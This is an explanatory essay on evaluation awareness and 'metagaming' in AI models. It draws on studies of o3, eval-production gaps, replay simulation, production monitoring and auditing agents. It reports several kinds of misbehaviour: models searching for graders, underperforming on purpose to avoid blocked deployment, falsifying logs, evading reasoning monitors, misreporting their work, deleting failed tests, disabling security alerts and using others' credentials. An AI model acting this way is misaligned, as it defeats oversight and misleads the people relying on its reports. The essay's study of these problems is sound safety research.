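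In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research attributes Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicions of being tested mostly to the training that shapes its behavior, but o3's to its capabilities training.

Capabilities training could have this effect because a program or another model grades each attempt, so a model that works out what the grader checks can score higher. o3's reasoning fits this explanation. The model wrote more about reward as training went on, and it sometimes searched its working files for a grader it assumed was there. Given an impossible programming task, it considered which hidden tests might run after it submitted its answer and whether they would catch its workaround.

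In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, remarks about grading and oversight became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that newer OpenAI models showed a similar increase during training.

In one test, o3 was told that it was being evaluated and that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. In another version, a score below the threshold would block it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tried many definitions of evaluation awareness, and by these measures it rose significantly during training only in the first version, which gave o3 a reason to fail on purpose.

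### Why Schoen and Nitishinskaya prefer "metagaming"

In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for a model's reasoning about grading, reward or oversight that lies outside the scenario it was given. Evaluation awareness is a narrower concept. In five tests they examined closely, nearly all the responses that showed evaluation awareness also contained metagaming.

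They prefer the broader term partly because o3 often had no clear belief about where it was, so questions such as whether it thought it was in a test had no definite answer. In the log test, for example, one response referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment".

The same reasoning also matters in real use, because a model that follows an instruction only to avoid being caught by a monitor may break it when it believes nobody is watching. For example, Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that a model working with sensitive data might conclude that its actions are less likely to be logged.

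A model can also recognise an alignment test but misjudge which behaviour it rewards. For example, the model may think the test rewards following every instruction, when it rewards refusing dangerous ones.

Auditors who search for words such as "test" will miss some metagaming. o3 increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to whatever might be judging it. It also used "Redwood", apparently after the safety organisation Redwood Research, for many things related to deception or evaluation. In the five tests, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these terms only by reading many transcripts themselves.

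### Good and bad conduct

Metagaming, or reasoning about who might check its answers and what would earn a reward, did not reliably make o3 behave better. In one test, the model answers a private survey about upgrades it might receive, then must give a copy to a safety board that will refuse the upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. During capabilities training, o3 metagamed more and more in this test, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it started. In many other tests, the rate rose or stayed high. The written reasoning did not clearly explain why the model misbehaved, and it never showed the model playing a villain.

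The table compares the last copy from capabilities training with the o3 that OpenAI released after safety training.

| Test | Metagaming, before | Metagaming, released | Misconduct, before | Misconduct, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Questions with a reason to fail | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

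Despite the apparent success of the log test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model became honest for good reasons or stopped writing down its metagaming. They point out that a model could pass safety training by adjusting its guess about what the training rewards. Penalising written metagaming might only teach the model to hide it.

### Editing the model's reasoning

OpenAI and Apollo Research had already tested in 2025 whether a model's remarks about being tested affected its conduct. Covert misconduct became more common when they removed such remarks from the model's reasoning and less common when they inserted them. Hobbhahn treats this as evidence that models act on their suspicions of being tested.

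The experiment is more informative than a correlation because the task stayed the same. But an edit changes only the text, so whatever made the model say it was in a test may still make it suspect one. An inserted remark can also reveal what is being tested. A typical remark by o3, "This looks like a test of alignment", lets the model infer that good conduct is the right answer. Similar edits by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff had at most small effects on open-weight models, so the result may depend on the model or on how obvious the test's purpose is.

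### The same kind of decision in a test and in real work

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in a test with how they behaved in production. It covers agents that encounter a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task and must decide what to do. For example, an agent clearing out old files might find a note with a request not to delete a folder.

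The test measures whether models respect such warnings. For the comparison, Hsu and Arnesen used anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and looked for real decisions that turned on a comparable distinction. They then calculated

gap = success rate in the test − success rate in comparable production cases.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that in all six comparisons, the models respected warnings less often in the test than in production, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. A model that behaved well only under test would have respected them more often in the test.

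Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test attempts, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of production cases. Even the production figures are far higher than those of Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of internal Codex conversations and 0.03 per cent of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. Schoen and Nitishinskaya used other models and checked each flagged case by hand. The difference probably also reflects the situations studied, since Hsu and Arnesen looked only at moments when an agent faced a possible warning, whereas most conversations contain nothing that resembles a test of conduct.

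### What the model thought the test was for

Success depended heavily on what the model thought the test was for. Infobae gives a success rate of 61.3 per cent for attempts in which the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8 per cent for those in which it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection. The overall rate was 46.1 per cent.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions for an AI system in material it will read, such as a web page or a file. Developers train agents to ignore such instructions. A warning in a file can look similar, because it also tells the agent what to do and may not come from the user. An agent that mistakes the warning for a planted instruction and carries on would pass a prompt-injection test, but it fails this one.

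The figures alone do not prove that wrong guesses caused the failures, because clearer warnings could have made both the correct guess and the correct action easier. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models about the test. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its success. Telling it the correct purpose or a wrong one shifted success substantially in opposite directions.

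This is good evidence that a model's belief about a test's purpose can change how it behaves. It is weaker evidence about how much the models' own guesses about that purpose affected their behavior, because telling an agent that a test measures respect for warnings is close to telling it to respect them.

If every attempt had succeeded as often as those with the correct guess, the overall success rate would have risen by about 15 points, from 46.1 to 61.3 per cent. By this rough estimate, wrong guesses could account for the smallest gap but less than half of the largest. The largest gaps occurred in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose, so wrong guesses may have lowered their success rates by more than average. Other factors may also explain some of the difference.

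### Other models that respond to a test's purpose

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern in Qwen3 32B. The model's reasoning sometimes treated a harmful request as a test of its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes as a test of its limits. Whichever way the researchers steered the model, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it saw the request as a test of following instructions.

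This could help explain why, in Abdelnabi and Salem's experiment, the same model complied more often both when steering strengthened its awareness of tests and when steering weakened it. If steering changed the balance between the two beliefs as well as their strength, compliance would not necessarily rise or fall steadily with the amount of steering.

Training can also teach a model that graders reward bad conduct. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them badly designed or impossible. The model learned to cheat on graded work but still refused to escape onto the internet or help an ordinary user plan a terrorist attack. Anthropic could get it to do both by telling it that its work would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

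In peralice's experiment, by contrast, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when told about a test, perhaps because the added line mentioned behaviour. The model that Anthropic deliberately trained badly had learned to associate grading with getting the highest score by any means.

Whether recognising a test makes a model look better or worse than it is therefore depends on what the model thinks the test rewards.

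### How good the match was

Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that the match between test and production cases is approximate and that six models are too few for firm conclusions. Differences between the two sets of cases could produce a gap in conduct even if no model suspected a test.

Suppose an agent respects 90 per cent of clear warnings and 40 per cent of ambiguous ones, wherever it meets them. If 80 per cent of the warnings in a test are ambiguous, it succeeds in

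0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50 per cent of cases.

If only 20 per cent of the warnings in production are ambiguous, it succeeds in

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80 per cent of cases.

The gap is 30 points even though the agent behaves consistently. Matching cases by clarity would remove the gap, but researchers can match only features they can identify in the records. Test designers also tend to choose difficult cases, because a test that every model passes provides little information.

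*A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this problem evaluation-deployment mismatch. For example, suppose a model designs a company's computer security in a realistic test and believes the work is real. The test still may not predict how the model will behave in the security job it eventually gets.

The experiment with stated purposes avoids this difficulty because it compared results within the test instead of across two sets of cases. The evidence that beliefs about purpose matter is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact size of any gap.

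### Why the test still ranked models usefully

OpenAI reports in a post on how it measures alignment that models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in production. A test that underestimates every model by the same amount would leave their order unchanged.

But the gaps varied, so models with similar test scores could rank differently in production. Suppose model A succeeds in 50 per cent of test cases and model B in 40 per cent. If the test underestimates A by 10.2 points and B by 37.4, their production rates are 60.2 and 77.4 per cent, and B is the better model. With gaps in this range, only a lead of more than 27.2 points in the test guarantees a lead in production.

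Six models are also limited evidence of a general relationship. With only six, the correlation between two rankings must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. OpenAI does not say how strong the relationship was.

The test is therefore more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether one follows warnings often enough to be deployed. A score that understates how well a model behaves in real work might also lead a developer to delay its release or train it on similar tests. The model could then learn to infer what the tests measure, which would raise its score without changing how it responds to real warnings.

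### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Its system card, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra showed. According to thezvi, GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without mentioning it. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of reports on its work. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and so concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground on alignment.

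That conclusion is reasonable if awareness makes a model look better than it is. Hsu and Arnesen's result shows that awareness can also make a model look worse, so the similar scores could hide either an improvement or a decline. The omitted obstacles and the evasion of monitors are more directly concerning. If a model gets better at hiding its reasoning, researchers also lose the evidence that Hsu and Arnesen used to learn what it thought a test was for. thezvi accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they have access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

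More capable models also detect more flaws in a test. OpenAI mentions contradictory answers from tools, invented data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction. A new generation of models may easily detect that a setting is artificial even if the previous generation did not. OpenAI therefore combines fixed tests with observations of training and real use, and with AI agents that search for failures.

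### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI introduced deployment simulation, which uses past conversations to predict how a new model will behave after release. Researchers remove identifying details from a real conversation, cut it off at some point and have the new model continue from there. Because several models can continue from the same point, differences between their users and tasks do not distort the comparison.

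Replaying an agent's work is harder because a new model may run a command that the original model never ran, leaving no recorded result to use. OpenAI has another language model simulate the tool's output, using a copy of the project's files and the recorded commands and results.

The invented answers can reveal the simulation. A file might change its contents for no reason, or a program might report success after the agent has deleted something it needs. Even rare errors become likely over a long task. If each answer has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a noticeable contradiction, the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent over 10 answers and 63 per cent over 100. The method is therefore least convincing for the long tasks in which agents have the most freedom.

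Li and colleagues found with real coding sessions that the earlier replies in a replay can also affect how much it looks like a test, because another model wrote them.

Replays can also miss rare faults. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in a million. A replay of 100,000 conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of showing it, yet a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce it about 100 times a day. Developers can replay more conversations, but old ones may not contain the conditions that trigger a new model's faults.

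Another obstacle for outsiders is that OpenAI's records are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) examined whether researchers could use the public WildChat collection instead. However, the volunteered chats may not be typical, and a collection of chats cannot represent agents that work for hours with a company's files and tools.

### Monitoring real work

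Developers who monitor a model in production don't need to build a test that imitates production. OpenAI monitors models that its staff use for research, where the models have extensive access to tools and internal systems. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. A test designer might not have anticipated this misunderstanding.

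OpenAI once paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks after its monitoring revealed incidents. It then turned the failures into tests. OpenAI says that improving the model on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. This suggests that a fixed test can predict real conduct when it is based on real failures and tasks of realistic length.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that if a developer repeatedly turns the misconduct its monitors catch into tests and improves the model's scores on them, it may favour models that misbehave only when the monitors will not catch them. A drop in recorded incidents could then mean either that the model behaves better or that it hides its misconduct better. To tell which, the developer needs a check that does not depend on the same monitors.

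Outsiders can study real use if users share their records. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions from a public collection and from the research organisation Transluce's own work. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of sessions and made severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2 per cent. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

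A rate of 2 per cent is about 170 sessions in this collection, so an auditor does not need millions of records to find such faults. But the rate comes from particular users, tasks and models. OpenAI gives the same caution about its own monitoring, because its researchers do not use models as customers do. Safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next. A developer that waits for a dangerous fault to appear in real use may find it only after it has caused harm.

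### Agents that search for failures

OpenAI also gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for model misconduct. An auditing agent changes a task or its surroundings, observes how the model responds and uses the result to plan its next attempt. It can create conditions that rarely occur in real use and look for dangerous behaviour without exposing customers to it.

These audits have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task or removed validation checks that were in the way. Some models tried to leave a restricted environment to recover lost data, and others replaced missing records with invented ones without telling the user. OpenAI confirms such findings and turns them into fixed tests when its existing tests have missed the problem. It also checks whether its safeguards would detect and contain the behaviour.

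An adaptive search shows that a fault is possible but does not measure how often it would occur. If an agent needs 1,000 attempts to find a situation in which a model misuses a password, the rate in production might be far below one in 1,000 because the agent chose unusual situations. It might be higher if a common kind of task produces the same pressure.

The search can also fail because the model becomes suspicious. An elaborate situation that offers an easy way to cheat may look like a trap. If the model then behaves well, the auditing agent may reject the situation as harmless. When a model does misbehave, an auditor should check what it believed before concluding that it would do the same in real work. Hsu and Arnesen's models often ignored warnings because they misunderstood the purpose of the test.

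### Outside assessors with internal access

OpenAI bases everything it reports about production on records that outsiders cannot normally examine. On 16 November 2026, it signed agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, the testing organisation METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms. Depending on their task, assessors may receive copies of models from different stages of training, source code, training and test data, and access to monitoring systems and staff.

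Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developer, and whether strong tests can make models do so. They will also look for such attempts in internal use and assess whether the reasoning behind them would be detectable.

With this access to saved copies and training data, Apollo could repeat the o3 analysis on newer models and check whether their training rewarded guesses about graders, which test scores alone do not show. Goodfire's work on the models' internal activity could help when a model suspects it is being tested but does not write that down.

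Under the agreements, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

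thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had pledged in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo also has a history of working with OpenAI. It took part in the 2025 experiment on o3's reasoning, and Schoen, who works there, wrote the study of metagaming with Nitishinskaya of OpenAI. That experience should help Apollo know what to look for, but it also makes the assessment less independent than one by an organisation with no such ties.

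The first assessments focus on training and internal use. They could reveal faults that OpenAI's staff encounter, but customers give the models different tasks and access to different systems, so finding no faults would not show that the models behave as well for customers.
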